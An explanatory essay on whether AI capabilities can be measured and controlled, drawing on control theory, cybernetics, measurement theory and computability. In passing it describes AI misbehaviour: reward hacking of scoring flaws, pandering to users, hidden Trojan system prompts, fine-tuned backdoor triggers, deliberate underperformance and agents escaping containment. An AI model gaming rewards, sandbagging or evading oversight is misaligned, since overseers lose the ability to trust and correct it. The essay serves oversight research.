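# Can an AI System's Spontaneous Capabilities Be Measured, Monitored and Steered?

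## What it would take for a capability to be an engineering object

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text should come next. Its developers choose the training data, the size of the program and the training procedure, but they do not program its abilities individually. Abilities such as translation, arithmetic and finding security flaws in software come from training. Developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it, according to the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and officials.

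Some of these capabilities are dangerous, so companies and governments want to oversee them. They describe this oversight in engineering terms such as monitoring, thresholds and control. These terms fit only if a supervisor (software, people or both) can detect a capability, compare it with a limit and change it with a predictable result, as engineers do with temperature or speed.

A thermostat illustrates how much is required for something to be an engineering object. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an office that someone wants to keep within 2°C of 20°C. Temperature has a definition and a unit, and the limit is a number. A thermometer measures the temperature to within a known error, and a second thermometer can check the first. The heater moves the temperature in a known direction without changing anything else in the office.

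The ability to find software flaws is harder to measure and control than temperature. It has no unit. A model that finds 40 flaws in a set of programs is not necessarily twice as capable as one that finds 20, because the extra 20 may be far harder to find. Tests are the closest equivalent to a thermometer, but their results change with the wording of the request, the tools available and the time allowed. Developers can influence the ability through instructions, retraining and restrictions on access, but people who repair software use the same skill, so reducing it for attackers may also reduce it for them. Only the limit is easy to set, because a developer can choose one, but someone still has to express it in test scores or expert opinion.

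In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) gives four reasons for the difference. An AI system has many overlapping attributes, whereas a rod has a length; the system changes as developers train it further; nobody can read a capability directly off an instrument; and performance in one setting may not carry over to another. Psychologists face most of these problems when they measure intelligence, but they don't usually have to regulate what they measure.

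### How a language model works

A model's core is a mathematical function with adjustable values called weights, which number in the hundreds of billions in large models. The function takes in text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, and the cycle repeats. The numbers the function computes along the way are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

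Training begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce errors in its predictions over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that receive higher rewards more likely. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the reward comes from a second model trained on people's judgements of answers. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An agent is a model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The harness is the software around the model, including its tools, memory and retries.

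All this complicates a claim like "model M can find software flaws". Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with the central function alone and treat everything else, even the software that picks the next token, as background conditions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, ask evaluators to record the system's identity (name, version, fine-tuned or not) and its operating context (tools, settings, computing budget). Without that record, readers can't tell whether opposite results from two laboratories conflict or simply come from different systems or contexts.

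### Capability and propensity

Harding and Sharadin themselves propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The scare quotes are theirs, and they take no position on whether models have intentions. Under this definition, a model that refuses every request to find flaws may still have the skill. A failed test could therefore mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the test did not bring it out.

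More technical definitions agree that a capability is a regularity over many trials. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) does not diagnose a weakness from a single failed item, since the cause may be ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when the average score over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline, even after small changes in wording. It also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which would need training.

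But an average is a poor guide for a supervisor. If one unusual prompt in a thousand makes a model find flaws reliably, the average barely moves, yet an attacker needs only that prompt. For oversight, a capability therefore has to mean what a system can do under *some* input and set-up, whether or not it normally does it. A repeatable success is enough to establish such a capability, but no number of failures can rule it out.

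A propensity is what a system tends to do when left to choose. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference in mathematical form. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, commonly models the chance of success on a task as P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the task, a how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, so they multiply two such curves:

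P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. If u goes to infinity, so that no amount is too much, the formula becomes the one for capabilities.

One test item in the study offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance, an over-cautious one takes the $10, and only a chooser between these extremes takes the 50% chance, which has the highest expected value. The researchers used prompts to raise or lower four propensities in six families of models: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. The propensity strength they estimated on one benchmark (a standard set of test items) predicted behaviour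 on tasks they had held back, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone.

That is real evidence that a propensity can be measured on a scale, but it comes from favourable conditions. The researchers wrote easy multiple-choice questions so that skill would not affect the results, and they knew what to look for because they had induced the tendencies themselves. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more traits, on a scale from −3 to +3.

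The thermostat is a better analogy for propensity than for dangerous capability. An office should be neither too hot nor too cold, and a supervisor similarly tries to keep a propensity within a range. A dangerous capability has only an upper limit to stay below, and the supervisor wants to know the most a system could do under the most favorable conditions, with the best prompt.

### Where unplanned capabilities come from

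An emergent capability is one that arises from training, scale or interaction without the designers having specified it. In *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (Max Planck Law, 2024), Daria Kim distinguishes strong emergence, in which the whole gains causal powers that its parts lack, from weak emergence, in which the parts and their interactions fully account for the whole. She classes neural networks as weakly emergent because every output follows from arithmetic on numbers set by training. On this view, a network's capabilities can in principle be inspected. This gives a supervisor little practical help, however, because no one can use an account made up of billions of multiplications.

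Growth in scale is the best-known source. Nosrati and colleagues list three abilities that large models show and smaller ones lack: picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, following instructions for unfamiliar tasks, and reasoning in several steps. (Researchers dispute whether such abilities appear abruptly.)

Models also gain capabilities and habits from further training, without getting larger. When developers reward a chatbot for answers that users approve of, it can learn to pander to their opinions. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a system that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of its programming work. It is not settled whether reinforcement learning creates new skills or strengthens existing ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) examines this question, and distinguishes tasks where a model's chance of success is practically zero from those it solves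 reliably. The answer matters for oversight because a sensitive enough test might detect a weak version of a skill before training if training mostly strengthens existing skills, but not if it creates new ones.

The third source is interaction among many agents, which tests of one model at a time cannot detect. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) give herding and the amplification of bias as examples of risks that arise only when agents interact. The three sources require measurement at different times: at each new model size, after each round of training, and while groups of agents are running.

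### The loop and four tests

Chin and colleagues break a control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. For AI oversight, this gives a four-part cycle of system, reading, judgement and intervention. A reading is any signal the supervisor uses, such as a test score, a log, a chain of thought or a measurement of activations. The supervisor judges the reading against a limit. The intervention may be a new prompt, an edit to activations, retraining, a restriction or a shutdown, and its effect should show up in the next reading.

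The idea is older than AI. Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics in 1948 on the principle that machines and animals regulate themselves through feedback. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby added that a regulator needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it meets, a principle he called the law of requisite variety. Roger Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that a good regulator also needs a model of the thing it regulates. Later engineers applied feedback to self-organising machines in organic computing and other fields, and reinforcement learning developed in close contact with control theory. Nosrati and colleagues describe training on human feedback as a full control loop, with the model as the system, people's ratings as the signal and the learning algorithm as the controller. That loop runs only during training, whereas the *Singapore Consensus* defines control as monitoring a system after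 its creation and intervening where needed.

To say that a supervisor perceives, evaluates and regulates a capability is too loose to check. Four tests make the claim definite:

1. The reading is repeatable, with a known error.
2. The reading covers what matters.
3. The intervention has a predictable and limited effect.
4. The loop still works when it runs continuously.

The thermostat passes all four. AI oversight falls short, first on repeatability. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, rely mainly or solely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without error estimates. Even a steady rate can mislead about how often harmful requests get through in real use. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. The difference is much larger in practice because real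 users ask for sexual content over a hundred times as often. Multiplying the share of requests that get through by how common they are gives roughly one in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints about one in 800 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs.) A supervisor can allow for a large error by leaving a wide safety margin, but only if they know how large the error is.

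Coverage looks worse. Of the same 210 benchmarks, 170 test risks that their designers had already defined, with triggers fixed in advance, and only two search for wholly unforeseen behaviour. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The true gap is probably smaller, because those benchmarks are public and developers and government institutes also run their own tests. A test may also fail to measure what it is meant to measure without anyone noticing. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who claims to recognise forged Ming vases, and an examiner who shows him only vases from the Yuan dynasty. His score is evidence of his skill with Ming vases only if the two kinds are alike. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) similarly argues that many benchmarks rest on a contested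 definition of what they measure, or on none.

An intervention can fail by having unintended effects, as when a reward for pleasing answers produces flattery. It can also fail by changing the test score without changing the capability. For example, a model trained to decline requests to find software flaws will score near zero on a simple test. If the skill is merely latent, a different prompt brings it back, so the developers have recorded a change in capability when they only changed the model's propensity to use it.

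Continuous operation adds difficulties that a single successful trial does not reveal. Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat that measures once a year is useless however accurate it is. Developers can change a model, its tools and its harness many times in a year. Another difficulty is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Unlike an office with a thermometer, a model in training adapts to whatever its reward depends on. If the reward depends on the supervisor's reading, the reading may improve while what it is meant to measure does not.

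### Three answers in circulation

Perrier is among those who expect better instruments to solve the problem, and calls measurement "the flip side of control". Perrier proposes defining observable quantities at every layer of an AI system, from hardware signals to social effects, and giving each a scale and a standard. Perrier cites colour as a precedent, since it was long a stock example of something without quantity until physics described it in terms of spectra. Nosrati and colleagues share the ambition and want language models to be as trustworthy as electromechanical machines. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' results show what a first step can look like. Perrier offers an outline but no measurements, and acknowledges that some properties may be impossible to measure, in which case a proof of that would be useful.

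Others would limit a system's behaviour without trying to control its capabilities. The *Singapore Consensus* says that scientists still largely don't understand what goals today's systems have, if any, so alignment research in practice deals only with how they behave. Many of the tools it lists for use after release, such as filters, off-switches, human overrides and containment, work from outside the system. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that people can keep control of what they care about, such as a food supply, without directly controlling AI systems. This approach requires less of the supervisor, but it still needs some capability measurements, because whether a sealed computing environment will hold an agent depends on how good the agent is at finding software flaws.

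The third answer is no, for reasons of principle. Chin and colleagues discuss the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a self-reproducing system, never command it. The theorists instead recommend watching how a system operates and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control. That seems right, and it makes much of the disagreement one about words.

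Ashby's law is a stronger argument for pessimism. The *Singapore Consensus* presents it as the claim that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls, which human overseers of a very capable AI might never be. Yet a thermostat works despite being far simpler than the weather, because it only has to hold one temperature steady and can ignore disturbances that don't affect that temperature. The law is therefore a much bigger problem for a supervisor who wants to govern everything a model can do than for one who wants to keep it out of a particular network. To rule out the narrower aim as well, a pessimist would have to show that some important capability leaves no trace in any measurement the supervisor could take, or that no available intervention affects it. Control theory has formal versions of both conditions, called observability and controllability.

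## What theory says a supervisor can observe and control

Control theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with steering machines and processes. It describes a system's condition at any moment with a list of numbers called the state. In the early 1960s, the engineer Rudolf Kalman devised two tests. The observability test shows whether a supervisor's readings are enough to work out the state, and the controllability test shows whether the supervisor's interventions can bring the state to any desired value.

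### Kalman's tests

Suppose a supervisor looks after a room with a boiler in it. Let x₁ be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm, and x₂ the same number for the boiler. The room loses a tenth of its excess heat every minute, while a fault makes the boiler's excess grow by a tenth. The boiler has perfect insulation, so none of its heat reaches the room. With the two numbers written as a column x, the system follows the rule x(t+1) = A·x(t), where

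A = [[0.9, 0], [0, 1.1]]

and each inner pair of brackets holds one row. The only thermometer hangs in the room, so the reading is y = C·x with C = [1, 0].

Kalman's observability test counts how many of the rows C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ are linearly independent, where n is the number of state variables. The system is observable if the count is n. Here n is 2, but CA = [0.9, 0] is a multiple of C = [1, 0], so the count is 1 and the system is not observable. The thermometer gives the same readings whether the boiler is working normally or about to burst. If the boiler starts 1 degree too hot, it is 117 degrees too hot after 50 minutes, while the room stays at its normal temperature.

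If the insulation leaks a little, A becomes [[0.9, 0.1], [0, 1.1]] and CA becomes [0.9, 0.1]. This is not a multiple of C, so the system passes. Two readings now determine the boiler's starting temperature, since x₂(0) = 10·(y(1) − 0.9·y(0)). If the room readings are 0 and then 0.1, the boiler started 1 degree too hot.

The factor of 10 also multiplies the thermometer's errors. With a leak of 0.001, the factor would be 1,000. The system would still pass the test, but the supervisor would need an extremely accurate thermometer. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) describes a graded version of the test, using a matrix called the Gramian. Its small eigenvalues correspond to parts of the state that barely show in the output.

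The controllability test works the same way, but on columns. If the supervisor can only use an air conditioner in the room, the input acts through B = (1, 0), and the system passes if B and AB are independent. AB is (0.9, 0), a multiple of B, so the system fails even with the leak. Heat flows from the boiler to the room, but cooling the room does not affect the boiler. If the supervisor attaches the cooler to the boiler instead, B is (0, 1), AB is (0.1, 1.1), and the system passes.

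A supervisor with a leaky boiler and an air conditioner can therefore see the danger without being able to stop it. They can also hide the danger from themselves, because the air conditioner can keep the room at its normal temperature by removing 0.1·x₂ degrees every minute while the boiler keeps heating. The thermometer then shows nothing wrong, and the only sign of trouble is the air conditioner's growing workload. The same could happen with an AI product whose filter blocks more outputs every week while the number of harmful outputs that reach users stays flat. A supervisor therefore needs to log interventions as well as readings.

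Failing a test does not always matter. If the boiler's excess heat shrank by itself, nobody would need to see it or cool it.

### The cost of acting late

So far the supervisor has acted on up-to-date readings. In practice a reading takes time to collect and a correction takes time to apply. Take a single quantity x that should be zero, and a supervisor who subtracts a fraction k of the error at every step:

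x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t)

The error is multiplied by 1 − k each time, so it dies away for any k between 0 and 2. With k = 1.5 it runs 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on towards zero. If the supervisor only has the previous reading, the rule becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

and the error dies away only for k between 0 and 1. To see why, try a solution of the form λᵗ. It requires λ² − λ + k = 0, and once k exceeds 1/4 the two roots are complex numbers of size √k, which shrink under repeated multiplication only if k is below 1. With k = 1.5, an error that has stood at 1 for two steps goes to −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and 3.625. The supervisor keeps correcting an error that has already gone, and each correction creates a new one.

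Longer delays leave less room. With readings two steps old the limit on k falls to about 0.62, and with readings ten steps old to about 0.15. More accurate instruments would not help, because the readings in this example have no error at all. A supervisor who tests a system every three months, while its developers change it every week, has to correct gently or test more often. (This applies to graded corrections, such as retraining a model to be a bit less compliant. A shutdown needs no fine adjustment.)

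A regulator can respond to an error after it occurs or to its cause beforehand. Conant and Ashby (1970) use a cow to illustrate the difference in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A centre in the cow's brain generates heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Yet when someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, its temperature rises without first falling, because nerves in its skin detect the cold. Conant and Ashby argue that regulation by error always leaves some variation, while regulation by cause can in principle be perfect. Screening requests before they reach a model is regulation by cause, and retraining the model after an incident is regulation by error.

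### Reconstructing the state of a language model

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* whether language models are observable. In their very simple model, the state is the text in the context window, the last c tokens that the network can read. Each new token enters the window and the oldest one drops out.

The state of such a system is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the window holds four tokens and the prompt is "the cat sat on". After the model has written "the mat and slept", the prompt has left the window, which now contains only output that any reader has seen. In general, t steps of output reveal the last t tokens of the state, and c steps reveal the whole state, where c is the window length. If the prompt is visible too, the reader knows the state from the start. Anyone who also has the weights can recompute every activation.

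Liu and colleagues call the result relatively benign, but their more useful finding is that a system prompt can break it. Most chatbots start with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that users do not see. The researchers tested two small open models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, by giving each one 100 different hidden prompts, each a single token long, and comparing up to 100 tokens of output. In the worst case, about 35% of the hidden prompts led GPT-2 to write exactly the same text, and about 20% did so for LLaMA-2-7B. With an optimised user prompt, they reduced the largest indistinguishable group for GPT-2 to 1% of the hidden prompts, but never to a single prompt.

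They also constructed hidden prompts that act as Trojan horses. One made LLaMA-2-7B answer a question about the dangers of language models in exactly the words it would use under a harmless prompt, and then recommend a link. Finding such a prompt took less than ten minutes on old consumer graphics cards.

The percentages are weak evidence about today's products, which use much larger models and far longer system prompts. But two different hidden states can still produce the same visible text in these products. The result also depends on who is observing, because the company that wrote the system prompt can see it in the log.

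If a model reasons in ordinary text that the company stores but does not show, the company can reconstruct the model's state but an outside auditor can't, just as with a hidden prompt. If the model passes vectors of numbers from one step to the next instead of tokens, even the company may be unable to reconstruct the state from the final text. Liu and colleagues prove that this reconstruction is impossible for some models of this type. They do not prove this for all such models. In their experiments with a simple vector memory, an observer who knew the starting prompt but did not know one of the memory's settings could not tell apart up to 80% of that setting's possible values for GPT-2 and 30% for LLaMA-2-7B. A company could record the vectors, but people could not read them as they read a chain of thought.

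### A full record and an unknown capability

Even a perfect record of a system's state describes only what the system is doing in one run. That is not enough to determine which dangerous capabilities it has, because a capability is a property of the whole map from inputs to outputs, including inputs nobody has tried.

Someone could fine-tune a model to write working attack code when a request contains a certain ten-token phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. Even if the company running it stores every conversation and every activation, the log will contain no attack code until somebody types the phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token phrases, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10³⁰ years.

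The company also has the weights, which determine the model's response to every possible input. In a sense it therefore has all the information there is, but it still doesn't know whether any input produces attack code. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine whether White can force a win, yet nobody knows whether White can.

Engineers rarely meet this problem with Kalman's systems, because those systems are linear. In a linear system, the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each, so a few well-chosen tests determine the response to every input. A language model is not linear, so a phrase may have an effect that none of its words has alone, and the results of a thousand tests may not predict the result of the next.

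Liu and colleagues do not make this distinction when they conclude that text-only models without hidden prompts cannot serve as Trojan horses. This conclusion follows only for Trojan horses stored in the prompt. As they note, other researchers have planted Trojan horses in a model's weights by fine-tuning, and the reconstruction theorem holds for such a model too.

Observability in Kalman's sense is useful because it lets a supervisor check what a system has done. But to learn what the system could do, the supervisor has to try inputs or find a way to reason about the map itself.

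### How many responses a supervisor needs

Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a limit of another kind, on how well a supervisor can do with a small set of responses. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, write it as a formula:

minimum V(outcomes) = V(disturbances) − V(responses), or zero if that is negative

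V is variety in bits, which for equally likely possibilities is the base-2 logarithm of their number. If 64 disturbances can occur, their variety is 6 bits. A supervisor with 8 responses has 3 bits, which leaves at least 3 bits of variety in the outcomes, or 8 different outcomes.

For example, imagine a dial that starts at 0. Each disturbance pushes it up by 0 to 63 notches, and the supervisor, who sees the push, can turn it back by 0 to 7. If the dial ends at notch 8, the disturbance must have pushed it to a notch from 8 to 15. At most eight disturbances can therefore lead to the same final position, so the 64 possible disturbances lead to at least eight final positions. The supervisor can achieve this minimum by always turning the dial back to a multiple of 8, from 0 to 56.

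The calculation assumes that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. People who quote the law often leave this assumption out. It holds for the dial, because if the supervisor always turns back three notches, the 64 possible pushes still end at 64 different positions. It would fail if the supervisor could lock the dial, since all 64 disturbances would then end the same way and one response would be enough for all of them.

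Many safety measures are locks of this sort. Disconnecting an agent from the network stops every attack that needs the network, including attacks no one has imagined, so the supervisor does not have to match the agent's variety with a separate response to each attack. But disconnection also stops the agent from doing useful work on the network. The law applies again when a supervisor wants to allow the good uses and block only the bad ones.

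### Whether a supervisor must contain a model

"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a theorem much weaker than its title, which has become a slogan. The title implies that a supervisor who cannot model an AI system cannot regulate it.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator gives a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Regulation succeeds when the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. Suppose that when a room is hot, the regulator sometimes opens a window and sometimes turns on the heater, with different results. Always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome would make the outcomes vary less, so a regulator that mixes the two responses is not the best possible. If two responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator may as well always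 use one of them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives one fixed response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this assignment of responses to states a model.

They acknowledge that a regulator can be equally successful without being a model if it is "unnecessarily complex", so the word "every" in the title is too strong. They also measure success by how low the entropy of the outcomes is, which is odd because a room that is always at 50°C would count as perfectly regulated.

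Wentworth (2021) objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that almost anything counts as a model under this definition, including a regulator that just copies the system's state. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows this state perfectly, although learning the state is usually the hard part. A 2025 post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extends the argument to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

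Wentworth's own repair adds conditions under which a regulator does have to hold a model. The regulator is like a night guard who watches a building, writes a note and goes home, and must answer a question the next morning from the note alone. One word is enough if the only possible question is whether there was a fire, but if very many different questions can come up, the note has to contain everything the guard learned about the building that night.

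Wentworth proves a precise version of this. The proof assumes that the regulator receives information in stages, carries forward as little of it as it can, and still decides optimally. It also assumes that later information can change the decision problem in enough ways that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one case. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores is equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states, given what it has seen.

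*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that many simple artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent internal model. It shows that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings that change consistently with what it senses. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's description as much as to the regulator. The proof covers deterministic systems that move in discrete steps.

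Wentworth's result is the more useful of the two for oversight because it distinguishes supervisors by their task. A supervisor who must answer any question about an AI system from a summary of its logs needs something close to a full model of the system, while a supervisor with a single narrow task, such as blocking network access, may need hardly any model.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its knowledge

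More recent work addresses the reverse question of what the supervised system must contain. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents in a world with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agents pursue goals with several steps, such as reaching three states in a set order. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of these goals, its choices alone are enough to recover the world's probabilities to within a known error.

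The method is to offer the agent a bet. Suppose an action succeeds with an unknown probability P. The agent gets a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, by succeeding at most k times in 100 attempts at the action or by succeeding more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the likelier option. If P is 0.3, it will bet on "more than k" when k is 10 and on "at most k" when k is 50, and it will switch near 30. An observer can therefore estimate P from the switching point without looking inside the agent.

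If the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for all goals of up to n steps, the error in the estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 when n is 101 and about 0.007 when n is 10,001. Agents that can manage longer tasks must therefore have more accurate knowledge of their world. The exception is agents that care only about the immediate result. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from their choices.

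In a test on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the method's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that choose partly at random. An agent that randomises must still learn its environment, although the estimates become less precise and the failure rate δ has to stay below one half.

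This result is encouraging for a supervisor because it shows that a property of an agent's knowledge can be guaranteed from its behaviour, with an explicit error bound. It is also worrying because Richens and colleagues suggest that it explains some emergent capabilities. To do well on a few simple tasks, an agent has to learn how its world works, and that knowledge could in principle support any other task in the same world. A list of the tasks it trained on would then greatly understate what it can do.

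The theorem can't yet be used to monitor language models. Someone would first have to list the states and actions of the world, which is easy for 20 states but infeasible for the internet. The agent must also pursue the goals it is given. If it deliberately performs badly, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. Richens and colleagues also say they prove that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

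### The argument from undecidability

The most sweeping claim against control comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Rice's theorem extended this result to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs.

Suppose a checker could tell of any program whether it will ever delete a certain file. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then deletes the file. The new program deletes the file if and only if P stops, so the checker could decide whether P stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general. The same argument applies if the checker has to tell whether a program will ever harm a human being.

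In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than people. They assume that it would contain a program that includes every program a universal computer can run, with inputs that may be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating that program, which they argue is infeasible in theory as well as in practice.

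In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons correctly that a solution for the worst case would also cover the easier ones, but a proof that the worst case has no solution would leave the easier ones open. He grants this, and says that a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable because people can verify its source code.

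The main reply is that Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must give the right answer for all possible programs. It does not rule out a right answer for a particular program, or for a large class of programs that engineers have designed to be easy to check. For example, a program always stops if all its loops have a fixed maximum number of repetitions, and we can know this without solving Turing's halting problem.

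A bare language model belongs to a checkable class in a purely formal sense, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and its window can hold only finitely many inputs. With a window of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible windows. A computer could in principle check what the model does with each one, but in practice it could never finish. The obstacle is size, as with the ten-token phrase, and mathematicians may yet find shortcuts around size, but not around undecidability. Turing's problem applies again when an agent can write and run its own programs on a machine with plenty of memory.

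A supervisor can also block any program it is unsure about. The theorem rules out a checker that always answers "safe" or "unsafe" correctly, but not one that can also answer "don't know" and never calls an unsafe program safe. A time limit helps too, because running a copy of a program in isolation shows whether it deletes a file within its first million steps. Better still, the supervisor may not need a prediction. If an agent can pay invoices only through a small separate program that rejects any amount above £500, it cannot make a larger payment through that program, whatever happens inside the agent.

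This reply refutes the claim that mathematics rules out oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight will work. A checker that approved nothing more complicated than noughts and crosses would never make a dangerous mistake, but it would be too restrictive to be useful. The dispute is about how much useful AI would remain after a cautious supervisor had blocked everything doubtful. Yampolskiy thinks partial control is insufficient in most cases, because partial safety is impossible for risks to human survival and because technology will eventually force people to face the worst case. These are judgements about stakes and the future, and neither follows from Rice's theorem.

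### What theory leaves to measurement

The results above show what a supervisor can or cannot do if the system has a particular structure. They can rule out specific schemes, such as detecting a hidden prompt from outputs that are identical with and without it. But applying Kalman's tests to a capability, such as finding software flaws, would require equations with that capability as a state variable, and developers of language models don't write such equations.

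Mabrok and Zafari work in a setting closer to Kalman's than most. They study Mamba, a family of language models whose internal state follows an equation like the boiler's, except that the matrices change with every token. From these matrices they compute how strongly each token influences later states and outputs. They report that influence in three Mamba models was concentrated on recent tokens and in the middle and later layers. Content words had more influence than words like "the" and "of" in only one of the three. They present this as a behaviour that emerges with scale, but another of their models has the same number of weights and did not show it, so size alone cannot explain it. The score describes how information moves through a model, so a supervisor could know it exactly and still not know whether the model is capable of a particular task, such as breaking into a bank.

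Theory shows that a system can fail both of Kalman's tests, as the insulated boiler does. But someone has to take measurements to find out whether an actual AI system's skills are insulated in this way or affect something a supervisor can measure.

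## Supervising simulated swarms and other self-organising systems

A self-organising system consists of many simple parts that produce an overall pattern without anyone directing them. Ants, for example, find short paths to food by following each other's scent trails. Engineers have tried to supervise such patterns for more than twenty years, often in computer simulations, where they know every rule and can record every movement.

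### Controlled emergence

Organic computing, a German research programme, took up the problem in 2004, when the engineer Christian Müller-Schloer asked whether "controlled emergence" was feasible. Richter, Mnif and colleagues (2006), in *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing*, expected cars and factories to contain so many interacting components that nobody could design a response for every situation. They wanted the components to organise themselves and a supervisor to step in when the result was bad. Richter (2009), in *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems*, admits that controlling self-organisation may be a contradiction, because emergence works upwards from the parts while design works downwards from a goal.

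His main test case is a simulated cage of chickens. Each chicken follows a few simple rules. When one is wounded, others crowd around and peck at it, sometimes until it dies. No rule specifies this crowding, so it is emergent. The supervisor's only intervention is a noise that frightens the chickens apart.

The supervisor has two halves, an observer and a controller. The observer processes its data in five steps:

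1. The monitor records each chicken's position at regular intervals.
2. The pre-processor works out further quantities, such as speed from successive positions.
3. The data analyser reduces these to a few numbers about the whole flock, such as how clustered it is.
4. The predictor estimates how the numbers will develop, so that the controller can act before a crowd has formed.
5. The aggregator smooths out random fluctuations and passes the results to the controller.

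The controller holds a list of rules such as "in this situation, take this action", each with a score. It applies the rule with the best score for the current situation, measures what happens and adjusts that rule's score. A second level of the controller generates new rules and tests them in a simulation first, so that a bad rule does no damage. In Richter's experiments, the chickens under control are also simulated. The controller can also change what the observer measures. If the whole supervisor fails, the flock continues without it.

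This is the same loop of reading, judgement and intervention, with prediction and a trial in simulation added. Prediction reduces the harm from acting late, and the trial gives supervisors some evidence about an intervention before they use it.

### Measuring order in bits

The data analyser needs a number for how much order has emerged. Richter uses entropy, which measures how evenly a group is spread over a set of possibilities:

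H = Σ pⱼ · log₂(1/pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of the group in category j. Emergence is the highest possible entropy minus the actual entropy.

Suppose the cage has eight zones in a row. If the chickens spread out evenly, each zone holds an eighth of them and the entropy is 3 bits, the maximum. If they split evenly between two zones, the entropy is 1 bit, so the measure of emergence is 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

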